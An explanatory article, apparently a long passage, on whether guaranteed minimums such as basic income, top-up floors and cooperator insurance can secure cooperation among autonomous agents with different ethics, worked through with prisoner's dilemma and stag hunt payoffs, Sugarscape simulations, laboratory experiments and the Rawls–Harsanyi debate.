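# Can shared safety nets secure cooperation among agents with differing ethics?

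## What is a safety net for autonomous agents, and how does it differ from making them behave well?

In the study of interacting agents, a safety net is any arrangement that guarantees agents some resources whatever their moral views. An autonomous agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions in an environment it shares with others, though much of the theory applies equally to people. Researchers have proposed safety nets as a substitute for good behaviour from every agent, which is harder to get.

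Getting autonomous agents to share one ethics is hard because nobody controls all of them. Self-driving cars from rival manufacturers use the same roads, and software agents working for different owners trade in the same market or run on the same computer network. *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict* (Kremer-Herman and Milkowski, 2025) mentions the factory floor, the battlefield and the internet as places where agents from separate design teams meet. Whoever runs such a place can set some rules for it but cannot modify every agent's ethics to match.

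Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, make this independence part of their definition of a society. A population of AI agents qualifies only if each member can pursue its own objective, even when that conflicts with other members or the platform that hosts them. Three programs that plan, write and review code together don't qualify, because they have different jobs but a single goal. Agents that each seek their own profit in a market do, even if they all have the same aim. Burgess (2026) states the limit on control in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." By this rule, a carmaker may not promise a road free of reckless driving, because that promise would cover other companies' cars.

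### Four routes to cooperation

The most direct route is to mandate behaviour through rules that designers build into agents or that somebody enforces on them. Computer scientists call the built-in kind "social laws". Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. It was unrealistic for one person to program them all, and that person would have had to revise the programs whenever a robot arrived or left. A central controller or on-the-spot bargaining could be overwhelmed if it had to resolve every conflict. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore proposed conventions such as keeping to the right of the path. Each programmer gives up all plans that involve driving on the left, and in return can count on their robot not meeting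 another head-on.

How much a law restricts agents depends on its design. Under the crudest traffic law in the paper, robots on a grid of *n* by *n* cells follow one fixed loop through every cell. They never collide, but a robot may need on the order of *n*² steps to reach a nearby cell. A more elaborate law, for robots that can sense their immediate surroundings, also prevents collisions but allows nearly optimal paths.

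*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends social laws to settings where actions have uncertain results. The reward $E_i$ is what agent *i* would expect if it planned as though all the others kept to a default such as standing still. An environment is "α-robust" if every agent still gets at least $\alpha E_i$ when all of them plan this way. In one example, two agents start at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and must swap places. Without a law, neither can rule out a collision, so neither can guarantee itself a reward above 0. If a law lets them move only clockwise, each gets its full reward of 1.

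The guarantee assumes that every agent obeys, but Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that following some of the laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer. A language model's system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it to be polite and cause no harm, has the same weakness. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes the prompt as effectively a set of social laws, though it reads more like a list of principles than a rule a program can check.

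Rewards and punishments are meant for agents that would otherwise break the rules. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, describes a warehouse where robots from several designers return each tool to its storage place. A new designer then builds a robot that saves time by not returning tools, and other robots fail at their tasks. In the numerical version, two law-abiding agents get 2 each, a cheat gets 10 while its law-abiding partner gets −10, and two cheats get −5 each. The remedy is to build some reliable agents that respond to cheating by cheating from then on, and to make this policy public and unalterable. A cheat can then get no more than −5 from a punisher. If there are enough punishers, cheating is no longer worthwhile and they never have to carry out the threat. This works only if the original designer controls enough agents, those agents can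 find out who cheated, and the newcomers respond to incentives.

With negotiated agreement, designers set the rules of bargaining and leave the outcome to the agents. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, studies which offers and counter-offers those rules should permit when the agents serve separate, self-interested parties. One aim is stability, so that no company gains by later building a more manipulative agent. Agents can also bargain from their users' ethical preferences. Pairs of robots that did so in tests reported in *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) agreed in more than 73% of scenarios. But some encounters have no full solution, because no state of the world satisfies both parties' goals.

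Guaranteed provision changes agents' circumstances without trying to change their conduct. Milkowski, Gupta and Kremer-Herman propose it in *A Little Bit Goes a Long Way* because they regard universal cooperation as impossible to enforce. Their example is a traffic system that pays every self-driving car a regular allowance of tokens. Defensively programmed cars could exchange tokens to avoid systematic exploitation by less scrupulous ones. The paper does not specify what a token would buy, but right of way at a junction is one plausible reading. The approach needs an environment that agents deal with repeatedly and that has resources to distribute, so it does nothing for a chatbot that never interacts with another agent.

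Provision still requires some authority. Somebody has to run the traffic system, fund the tokens and make other cars honour them. But this authority only needs to control the road and its resources, not what goes on inside each car.

### Kinds of safety net

The simplest kind is a flat payment: the same amount for every agent at regular intervals, without conditions. Universal basic income (UBI) is the best-known case. BIEN's *About basic income*, a page by the international network that promotes education on the subject, lists five characteristics, and Milkowski and colleagues use the same five for artificial agents:

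- universal: everyone receives it
- unconditional: there is no means test and no requirement to work
- in cash: recipients decide what to spend it on
- individual: it goes to each person, not to households
- recurring: it arrives at regular intervals, not as a single grant

None of the five sets an amount, so a payment too small to live on can still be UBI. Stanford's *What is Basic Income* separates UBI from "guaranteed income", which is also regular, unconditional cash but goes only to specific residents. For artificial agents, "cash" means a resource they can use as they please. Milkowski and colleagues ran their tests in Sugarscape, a simulated society whose agents live by gathering sugar and spice on a grid, and paid the agents in these goods. BIEN would count food as payment in kind, but Sugarscape agents can eat, trade or lend sugar and spice, or use them to repay loans.

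A top-up floor raises any outcome below a set minimum to that minimum and leaves higher outcomes unchanged. A need-based transfer goes only to an agent that has fallen below a survival threshold, and creates no debt. Insurance for cooperators compensates an agent that cooperated when its partner did not.

Suppose three agents finish a round with 0, 2 and 9 units. A flat payment of 2 to each leaves them with 2, 4 and 11 and uses 6 units. A floor at 2 leaves them with 2, 2 and 9 and uses 2 units. If survival takes 1 unit, a need-based transfer gives 1 unit to the poorest agent and nothing to the others. Insurance depends on why that agent has nothing, so it pays if a partner exploited the agent, but not if the agent had bad luck or cheated and got caught out.

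The cheaper schemes need more information. To make a flat payment, the provider only has to know which agents exist. For a floor or a need-based transfer, it must also know what each agent holds, and insurance requires a reliable record of what each agent did. Insurance still counts as a safety net in the sense used here because its payout depends on how an agent acted, so an egoist and an altruist who both cooperated and both lost out receive the same amount.

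### Social dilemmas, fear and greed

Cooperation needs support because of social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to "defect", the usual term for refusing to cooperate. With a common choice of numbers, the payoffs (own payoff first) are:

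| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the 5 the temptation (*T*), the 3 the reward (*R*), the 1 the punishment (*P*) and the 0 the sucker's payoff (*S*). A player scores higher by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). If both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

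A player has two separate reasons to defect, which *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines as differences between payoffs. Greed is *T* − *R*, the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is *P* − *S*, the loss from being the only one to cooperate. Neither term refers to an emotion. In this table greed is 2 and fear is 1, while in the warehouse story greed is 8 and fear is 5.

In the stag hunt, a hunter may desert out of fear but not greed. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can desert and catch a hare alone. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* gives the order of payoffs as *R* > *T* > *P* > *S*, where the prisoner's dilemma has *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. If we swap the 5 and the 3, so that the reward is 5 and the temptation 3, a hunter who is sure of the other's help has no reason to desert. But a hunter who has doubts may desert. If the other hunter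 shows up with probability *p*, going for the stag brings 5*p* on average and deserting brings 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the stag is the better bet only when *p* is above one third. Although defection does not always pay in this game, researchers usually group it with the social dilemmas.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Members can contribute to a pot, which is multiplied and shared among everyone, whether or not they contributed. The standard version divides the pot equally, while *When greediness and self-confidence meet in a social dilemma* (2023) studies a variant that divides it unequally. Suppose four players have 10 units each, and the pot doubles and is split equally. If all contribute everything, each ends with 20, and if nobody does, each keeps 10. A lone holdout ends with 25, which is 5 more than by contributing, so greed is 5. A lone contributor ends with 5, which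 is 5 less than by holding out, so fear is also 5.

### What "differing ethics" means in a model

Simulations need moral views in a form that a program can execute. The Sugarscape studies mostly use a selfishness weight *s* between 0 and 1. In the algorithm of Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2024), in *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, an agent *d* scores each possible action *a* by the happiness *h* it would bring to everyone it affects:

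$$U(a) = s\,h_d(a) + (1-s)\sum_{p \neq d} h_p(a)$$

An egoist (*s* = 1) counts only itself, and an altruist (*s* = 0) counts everyone except itself. A utilitarian (*s* = 0.5) counts its own happiness exactly as much as that of any other single agent, rather than giving itself half of the total weight. In an unavoidable crash, the egoist car saves its passengers, the altruist car saves the bystanders, and a simple utilitarian car saves whichever group is larger. The Sugarscape studies also use a cruder greedy agent, which picks whatever action brings it the most resources. *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents* (Kremer-Herman and Jiang, 2025) treats it separately from the egoist because the egoist, though just as selfish, chooses with the fuller calculation above.

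*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies the same idea to two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with weight *s* playing against a cooperator values cooperating at 3*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 and defecting at 5*s*, so it cooperates whenever *s* is below 0.6. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 5(1 − *s*) and defecting at 1, so it cooperates whenever *s* is below 0.8. A utilitarian therefore cooperates with anyone. When it meets an egoist, it gets 0 and the egoist gets 5.

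Many moral views do not fit on this scale. A rule-following agent does what its rule requires without comparing payoffs. In one formal example in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, an agent must pay a fee if it enters a park. Virtue-based agents have character traits instead. Milkowski and colleagues cite an earlier Sugarscape model of Aristotelian ethics in which temperance moderated how much an agent consumed. Such an agent may leave food for its neighbours without giving their happiness any weight.

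A population has differing ethics only if its members follow different ethical rules. Kremer-Herman and Gupta tried 101 values of *s*, but all the agents in any one run shared the same value, so their experiment compares uniform societies and provides little evidence about how an altruist fares among egoists.

### Three meanings of "cooperation"

Cooperation can mean a cooperative act, in which an agent gives something up so that others do better. Examples are choosing to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and leaving a rich patch of sugar to a hungrier neighbour.

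It can also mean the absence of conflict. The agents that Fernandez and colleagues study circle the grid clockwise and stay out of each other's way, but they never help each other.

Or it can mean a good collective outcome, whatever the agents' motives. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses a common measure, the sum of all the agents' rewards. That sum ignores distribution, so rewards of 3 and 3 score the same as 6 and 0. The Sugarscape studies instead measure survival, population, lifespan and similar figures for the whole society.

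A safety net may produce good collective outcomes without anyone cooperating. If two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma each receive 2 units from outside, each ends with 3, the same as under mutual cooperation, but neither has cooperated and someone else has supplied the 4 units. Milkowski and colleagues make a claim of this kind when they call a small basic income a "surrogate" for cooperation. With it, societies of greedy agents did as well as cooperative ones or better on most of their measures, though the agents stayed just as greedy. Such agents may still attack each other, and Kremer-Herman and Milkowski found that the income no longer substitutes for cooperation once the gains from attacking are large enough.

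## How could a guarantee change what an agent chooses?

A small basic income left greedy Sugarscape agents as greedy as before, as simple game theory would predict. Whether a guarantee changes an agent's choice depends on which payoffs it raises and on what the agent cares about besides resources. The numbers below are illustrations, not experimental results. Most use the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited while cooperating.

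### Flat payments and the size of the payoffs

Suppose every player receives 2 extra units per round, whatever happens. The four payoffs become 7, 5, 3 and 2. Defecting against a cooperator still brings 2 more than cooperating, and defecting against a defector still brings 1 more. An agent that only maximises its expected resources therefore makes the same choice as before, and would do so even if the payment were 200.

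Concern for others does not change this result. An agent with selfishness weight *s* values its own payment at 2*s* and its partner's at 2(1 − *s*), so together the payments add 2 to the value of every option. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) gives a general version. It defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep, while trading the rest with each other, and still all find cooperation worthwhile. Adding a constant to every reward does not change that level. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates the level for games too complex to solve on paper by training agents to play them. In one apple-harvesting game with seven agents, average collective reward was 540 when each agent kept 29% of its own reward and 295 when each kept 33%. In theory, a fixed bonus for every agent would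 not change how much they could keep and still find cooperation worthwhile.

A flat payment can therefore affect choices only in other ways, such as by changing the agent's attitude to risk or its chances of surviving or meeting the same partner again. Designers can also build agents that become less greedy as their reserves grow.

### When survival is at stake

Suppose an agent dies if it ends a round with less than 1 unit. If it defects, it gets 5 units against a cooperator or 1 against a defector, so it survives either way. If it cooperates, it gets 3 against a cooperator but 0 against a defector, so it survives only if its partner cooperates. A utilitarian (*s* = 0.5) would normally cooperate with anyone, but one that puts survival before its ethics has to defect unless it is sure its partner will cooperate.

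A flat payment of 1 raises the cooperator's worst outcome from 0 to 1. Both choices are then safe, so the agent can follow its ethics and cooperate. An egoist in the same position still defects, because its ethics never favoured cooperation. A payment of 0.5 would be too small to keep an exploited cooperator alive, while a payment of 3 would make it richer without changing its choice. A need-based transfer of 1 would give the same protection and cost less, since the provider would pay only after a cooperator was exploited.

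De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, built a fuller model around a "desperation threshold": an agent whose resources drop under this level suffers a heavy penalty. In each round an agent has three options:

- forage alone, which costs 1 unit and returns 1
- cooperate in a group of five, which brings a net gain of 0.2 if nobody in the group steals and a loss of 1 if somebody does
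- join a group and try to steal what it produces, which brings 5 with probability 2/3 and a punishment of 10 with probability 1/3

Stealing gains nothing on average, but it can lift an agent above the threshold when foraging and cooperating can't. Without the model's random fluctuations, an agent with −3 units and a threshold of 0 would stay at −3 by foraging alone and reach −2.8 at best by cooperating. Stealing would take it to 2 with probability 2/3. A failed theft would drop it to −13, but the other two choices would also leave it below the threshold. De Courson and Nettle calculated the best action at each level of resources and found that desperate agents should steal even when heavier punishments made stealing lose resources on average.

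They then simulated populations of 500 agents with average resources of 5.5. When the standard deviation was 3, few agents stole at the start, trust grew and almost everyone eventually cooperated. When it was 4, more agents started out desperate. If roughly 10% or more of agents stole in the first round, better-off agents stopped cooperating and foraged alone, so average resources never grew. In populations close to this tipping point, very severe punishment made things worse, because a single failed theft left an agent so poor that it had to keep stealing.

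Reducing inequality after 16 rounds rescued a trapped population. A few agents stopped stealing, trust recovered, and then most of the population started cooperating. A safety net that lifts the poorest agents over the threshold should work the same way. It would also change the behaviour of agents that never needed help, since only distrust had kept them from cooperating.

In the model, a safety net could also fail in two ways. First, if punishment is so light or rare that stealing is profitable on average, comfortable agents steal too, because they can absorb a punishment. A generous payment could then move agents from the middle range, where they cooperate, into the comfortable range, where they steal. Second, the threshold may rise with average wealth, which De Courson and Nettle think is likely for people in rich countries. If it rises by as much as average wealth does, a flat payment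 to everyone leaves the poorest as desperate as before. Help that goes only to the poorest would still bring them closer to the threshold.

Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023), in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, tested the threshold idea in four experiments with 1,000 British and American adults. Participants played online in groups of eight and could work alone, cooperate or steal. In the threshold condition, players lost some of their final pay for every round they spent below a set number of points. In the third experiment, the threshold was 200 points and players were randomly assigned to start with 180, 190 or 200. Being below 200 more than tripled the odds of stealing when the penalty applied and made almost no difference when it did not. Among players below 200, the penalty multiplied the odds of stealing by about 2.6. Removing the penalty resembles guaranteeing subsistence,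 because players can still be poor but poverty is no longer a disaster. The experiment is therefore fairly direct evidence that such a guarantee would reduce theft, at least when the stakes are small.

The experiments are weaker evidence that cooperation would follow. In the first two, players trusted each other less after more stealing, and those with little trust preferred to work alone. In the fourth, some sets began with unequal points. The odds of stealing in the first four rounds of these sets were about twice those in equal sets, but trust was no lower and cooperation no less common. Many poor players rose back above the threshold within those four rounds, so the inequality may have been too brief to damage trust.

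### How a floor removes fear

Agents can have reason to fear cooperating even when their survival isn't at stake, as in the stag hunt. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012) uses a simple version of this game to study guarantees. Two hunters who go for the stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes for it alone gets 0, and a hunter who chases a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If the partner joins the stag hunt with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average, so it does at least as well as chasing a hare only if *p* is at least 0.75.

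A top-up floor of *f*, for any *f* up to 3, gives the lone stag hunter *f* instead of nothing. Hunting stag now pays if

$$4p + f(1-p) \ge 3, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p \ge \frac{3-f}{4-f}$$

With a floor of 1, the required probability falls to two thirds, and with a floor of 2, it falls to one half. With a floor of 3, a hunter has nothing to lose by trying for the stag, however unreliable the partner is. If the floor persuades both hunters to go for the stag, it pays out nothing, because neither ends below it. A flat payment of 2 to each hunter uses 4 units every round and leaves the required probability at three quarters, since hunting stag then brings 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and hunting hare brings 5.

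A flat payment can make a risk-averse hunter slightly more willing to hunt stag. Suppose a hunter values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. Without a payment, this hunter needs *p* to be at least 0.87 before it will hunt stag. With a flat payment of 5, it needs only 0.78, because a lone stag hunter no longer ends up with nothing. Larger payments bring the figure closer to 0.75 but never below it. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the payment has no such effect on an agent that cares only about itself, because defecting brings more whatever the partner does.

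Lee's most familiar real-world example is deposit insurance. Two people each have $100 in a bank that will fail if either withdraws. If both leave their money in, each earns $10. If only one withdraws, that person breaks even and the other loses $100. If both withdraw, each loses $50. Staying is better only if the other depositor is more than five-sixths likely to stay, so a rumour can start a run. Insurance that repays the deposit with interest makes staying worth $10 in every case. Neither depositor then has to guess what the other will do, and if both stay, the insurer pays nothing.

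But the depositors must believe the promise. Lee points to Iceland in 2008, where the three big banks had assets 11 times the country's annual output and voters rejected a plan to repay foreign depositors. In the stag hunt, if a hunter thinks there is an even chance that anyone will honour a floor of 2, the floor is worth 1 on average, and the required probability rises from one half back to two thirds.

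### Why greed remains

The stag hunt involves only fear, while the prisoner's dilemma involves both fear and greed. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also describes the game of chicken, which involves greed but no fear, because each player would like to exploit a cooperator but would rather be exploited than have both players defect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a top-up floor of 1 raises the exploited cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Fear falls from 1 to 0, because a player whose partner defects now gets 1 either way. Greed stays at 2, because a player who exploits a cooperator still gets 5 instead of 3. An egoist that expects any chance of cooperation from its partner therefore still defects. A floor of 2 also raises the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2, but greed stays at 2 because the 5 and the 3 are both above the floor. A floor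 of 3 makes mutual defection as good as mutual cooperation, so the players no longer have a reason to seek mutual cooperation.

Insurance for cooperators can push fear below zero. If it pays 2 units to an exploited cooperator and nothing to anyone else, cooperating with a defector brings 2 and defecting brings 1. The prisoner's dilemma has become chicken. An egoist now cooperates only if

$$3p + 2(1-p) \ge 5p + (1-p), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

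where *p* is again the chance that the partner cooperates. The insurance thus encourages cooperation only among agents that expect little of it. If they come to believe that the insurance works and that others are cooperating, defecting becomes the better choice again.

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, expected this problem and tested for it with groups of people who could contribute to a shared benefit. One version gave contributors a "money-back guarantee" if the group effort failed, which removed fear of losing their contribution. Another required everyone to pay a fair share if the effort succeeded, which removed greed, the temptation to benefit without contributing. In three replications, the money-back guarantee did no better than the ordinary dilemma, while the fair-share rule significantly increased contributions. Participants' expectations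 of each other gave some support to the idea that the guarantee undermined itself, but did not fully explain the result.

Lee concludes that guarantees suit benefits that a group can withhold from people who don't contribute. Only people who buy a discount voucher can use it, so promising a refund if too few sign up doesn't let anyone free-ride. University staff who want to hire a lobbyist have a harder problem, because colleagues who gave nothing would also get any pay rise the lobbyist wins.

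Researchers disagree about how much the fear of cooperating alone matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. The risk of cooperating alone best explained how often people cooperated in one-off games, while temptation best explained it in games with a fixed number of rounds. The one-off result would favour safety nets. But Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found that some of those games were not prisoner's dilemmas by the standard definition. After removing them and allowing for the gain from mutual cooperation, they found no significant effect of either risk or temptation.

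They then ran three experiments with 1,993 people. The clearest test used eight games in which risk, temptation and the gain from mutual cooperation varied independently. Lower risk did not reliably increase cooperation in any experiment, but a larger gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection did in all three. Greater temptation reduced cooperation when people played all eight games but had no significant effect when each person played only one. Participants risked small sums, not their survival, so the results are weak evidence about how desperate agents would behave. They do count against the idea that removing fear alone would secure cooperation among agents with enough to live on.

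The results also suggest that a guarantee could discourage cooperation. A floor of 2 cuts the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which mattered most to the participants, from 2 units to 1. A flat payment keeps the gap at 2, but Gächter and colleagues measure all three incentives as proportions. By those measures, a payment of 2 lowers the risk of cooperating from 1 to 0.33, but also lowers the gain from mutual cooperation from 0.67 to 0.4. If people think in proportions and count the payment as part of the game, a flat payment could make them less cooperative.

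### When agents meet again

Repeated meetings give even an egoist a reason to cooperate. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a chance δ that they play another. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects in every round. An agent that defects gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation can last if

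$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

A flat payment cancels out of this fraction, so the bar stays at 0.5. A top-up floor of 2 raises the bar to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds, because mutual defection now brings 2. A cheat then loses only 1 in each later round and must expect twice as many later rounds before cooperating becomes the better choice. At a floor of 3, a cheat loses nothing in later rounds, so cooperation between egoists cannot last.

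A guarantee may also raise δ by keeping agents alive. Suppose two agents meet again if both survive the round, and each has a 70% chance of surviving. The chance of another meeting is then 0.49, just too low for cooperation. If a flat payment raises each agent's chance of survival to 80%, the chance of another meeting rises to 0.64 and cooperation becomes possible. If a top-up floor of 2 improves survival by the same amount, 0.64 is still too low, because cooperation under that floor requires a chance of two thirds.

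The effect depends on the level of the floor. A floor of 1 removes the fear of being exploited but leaves the threshold for cooperation at 0.5, because mutual defectors already get 1. Only a floor above that payoff weakens the punishment for defecting. In a game like this, a provider that wants egoists to keep cooperating should not promise them more than they would get from mutual defection.

Laboratory evidence supports the theory of the bar for cooperation, though not specifically the effect of floors on that bar. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, repeated prisoner's dilemmas ended at random, and a higher chance of another round reduced opportunism by about as much as theory predicts. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience if the incentives could not support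 it. Their 2018 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also found cooperation more likely when it could be an equilibrium, meaning no player would gain by changing course alone.

Economists have found a similar side effect in models of insurance. When people cannot fully enforce private agreements to share risk, they may rely on the threat of excluding anyone who breaks one. Public insurance weakens this threat by making exclusion less painful. According to *Public versus Private Risk Sharing*, it can displace so much private sharing that people end up with less insurance in total. If private insurance is missing for unrelated reasons, public insurance generally helps.

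Fear of a shared disaster can also sustain cooperation. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models groups of AI researchers who each decide whether to take on the burden of following ethics guidelines. If too few comply, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. Cooperation was most likely in small groups where the burden was light and members saw a high risk from failure.

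A floor on total losses can weaken an agent's reason to cooperate. Suppose a researcher has 1 unit, complying uses up 0.2, and the group needs this one person's compliance to avoid an even chance of losing everything. Complying leaves 0.8, while refusing leaves 0.5 on average, so the researcher does better to comply. With a floor of 0.7, refusing leaves either 1 or 0.7, an average of 0.85, so the researcher does better to refuse. A safety net should remove the fear that a partner will defect, but a floor on total losses also reduces the fear of collective failure.

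### How the effect depends on an agent's ethics

Agents that care about others respond to a floor differently from egoists, because the floor protects the agents they exploit as well as themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma without a floor, an agent cooperates with a known cooperator if its selfishness weight *s* is at most 0.6. With a floor of 1, an exploited partner gets 1 instead of 0, so exploitation is worth 5*s* + (1 − *s*) to the agent. Cooperation is still worth 3, so the limit on *s* falls to 0.5, and with a floor of 2 it falls to one third. The limit falls because the floor reduces the harm exploitation does, so an agent must care more about its partner to refrain from exploiting it.

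The floor has the opposite effect when an agent knows its partner will defect. Without a floor, the limit on *s* for cooperation is 0.8, because a more selfish agent will not accept 0 to give its partner 5. With a floor of 1, the agent gets 1 whether it cooperates or defects, so every agent with *s* below 1 cooperates and a pure egoist is indifferent.

Most agents do not know in advance what a partner will do. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, a floor of 1 changes the case for cooperating by

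$$s(1-p) - (1-s)p = s - p$$

The first term is the value of the agent's own protection if the partner defects, and the second is the weight it no longer gives to harming a partner that cooperates. The floor therefore favours cooperation when *s* is greater than *p* and works against it when *s* is smaller. A selfish agent with *s* = 0.9 that expects its partner to cooperate only 10% of the time would defect without the floor but cooperate if it were in place. An agent with *s* = 0.55 that is 95% sure its partner will cooperate would cooperate without the floor and defect if it were in place. In a mixed population, the same floor can make suspicious, selfish agents more likely to cooperate and make trusting, moderately caring agents less likely to.

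A floor of 2 changes even a utilitarian's choice. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines a social dilemma partly by the condition that two cooperators together get more than an exploiter and its victim. Without a floor, two cooperators get a total of 6, while an exploiter and its victim get 5. A floor of 2 raises the victim's payoff from 0 to 2, which brings the second total to 7, so a utilitarian that counts only the two players prefers to exploit a cooperator. If it also counted the 2 units as a loss to whoever funds the floor, it would go back to cooperating.

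Neither a payment nor a floor changes the choice of a strict rule-follower. An agent that must always cooperate will do so even with a defector and end up with 0. If it needs 1 unit to survive, a guarantee of that much keeps it alive for the next round. Safety nets can therefore change how much cooperation a society contains, without changing how any agent chooses, by keeping unconditional cooperators alive. They also keep exploiters alive, so the net effect depends on which agents would otherwise have died.

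### Predictions that evidence can test

The table compares the thresholds under different guarantees. The "stag hunt" column gives how likely the partner must be to join for hunting stag to be worthwhile, and the "another round" column gives how likely egoists must be to meet again for them to be able to sustain cooperation. The last two columns give the highest selfishness weight at which an agent cooperates.

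| Guarantee | Stag hunt | Another round | *s*, partner cooperates | *s*, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Flat payment of any size | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Top-up floor of 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Top-up floor of 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

These calculations lead to several predictions about simulations and experiments:

- If a flat payment improves a society of greedy agents, the improvement should appear in survival and related measures, with no greater willingness to forgo a gain for others' sake.
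- The first units of a flat payment should matter most. Once agents are safe from starvation, larger payments should have little further effect on their choices.
- Guarantees should work well where agents hold back only because they distrust each other, and poorly where exploitation pays. The more an agent can take from a victim, the less a guarantee should help.
- In long relationships, a top-up floor above the payoff from mutual defection should erode cooperation between egoists, while a flat payment should not.
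- In a mixed population facing scarcity, a guarantee should change the conduct of agents that already care about others but cannot afford to show it. Egoists should go on exploiting anyone it pays them to exploit.

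## Would agents with different ethics agree to a guaranteed minimum?

Agents are more likely to fund a guaranteed minimum willingly if their own ethics support it, but they can support it for different reasons. An egoist may want insurance, while an altruist may want to protect the poor. Philosophers have defended a guaranteed minimum from several rival starting points, and experimenters have tested whether groups of people, and later groups of AI agents, would agree on one.

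### Choosing without knowing your place

The best-known argument comes from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing rules for their society from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, race, gender, talents, religion and idea of a good life. They cannot rig the rules for their own group because they do not know which group that is. Rawls argued that they would secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would then allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off, a rule he called the "difference principle".

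The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar device in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity* that someone who has an equal chance of becoming anyone, and who maximises expected utility, ends up a utilitarian.

Harsanyi's version would settle many of the disagreements that the selfishness weight *s* describes. Suppose a society has *n* members with average happiness $\bar{h}$, and an agent is equally likely to become any of them. It expects $\bar{h}$ for itself and $\bar{h}$ for each of the others, so it values the society at

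$$s\bar{h} + (1-s)(n-1)\bar{h} = \big[s + (1-s)(n-1)\big]\,\bar{h}$$

The bracketed term is positive for any value of *s*, so egoists, altruists and utilitarians all prefer the society with the highest average happiness. This holds only if they measure happiness in the same way and are willing to gamble on the average. Rawls's choosers are unwilling to take that gamble.

An example that Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, gave to students shows how far apart the two conclusions can be. Each numbered column is a possible society, with yearly household incomes in dollars:

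| Income class | Share of households | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 32,000 | 28,000 | 31,000 | 21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | 27,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | 24,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | 19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | 13,000 | 17,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Low | 10% | 12,000 | 13,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 |
| **Average** | | 20,750 | 19,150 | 19,850 | 18,050 |

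The difference principle selects society 4, where the lowest income is highest, while maximising average income selects society 1. A guaranteed minimum is a compromise between them. It selects the society with the highest average income among those where everyone receives at least a set amount. With a minimum of $14,000, that is society 3.

Harsanyi's chooser cares about utility rather than income, so it may want a minimum too. Society 1 has an average income $900 higher than society 3, but it leaves one household in ten on $12,000. If living on so little harms a household by the equivalent of more than $9,000, a 10% chance of that harm outweighs the extra $900, and the chooser prefers society 3. Without an income threshold below which households suffer such harm, utilitarian support for a minimum is less secure. A chooser that values income by its square root, like the risk-averse stag hunter,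 still prefers society 1.

Rawls considered this compromise and objected that people would need a further principle to set the minimum. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, thought Rawls's own arguments pointed to the compromise anyway. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but they don't try to make the worst outcome as good as possible however much worse that makes the other outcomes.

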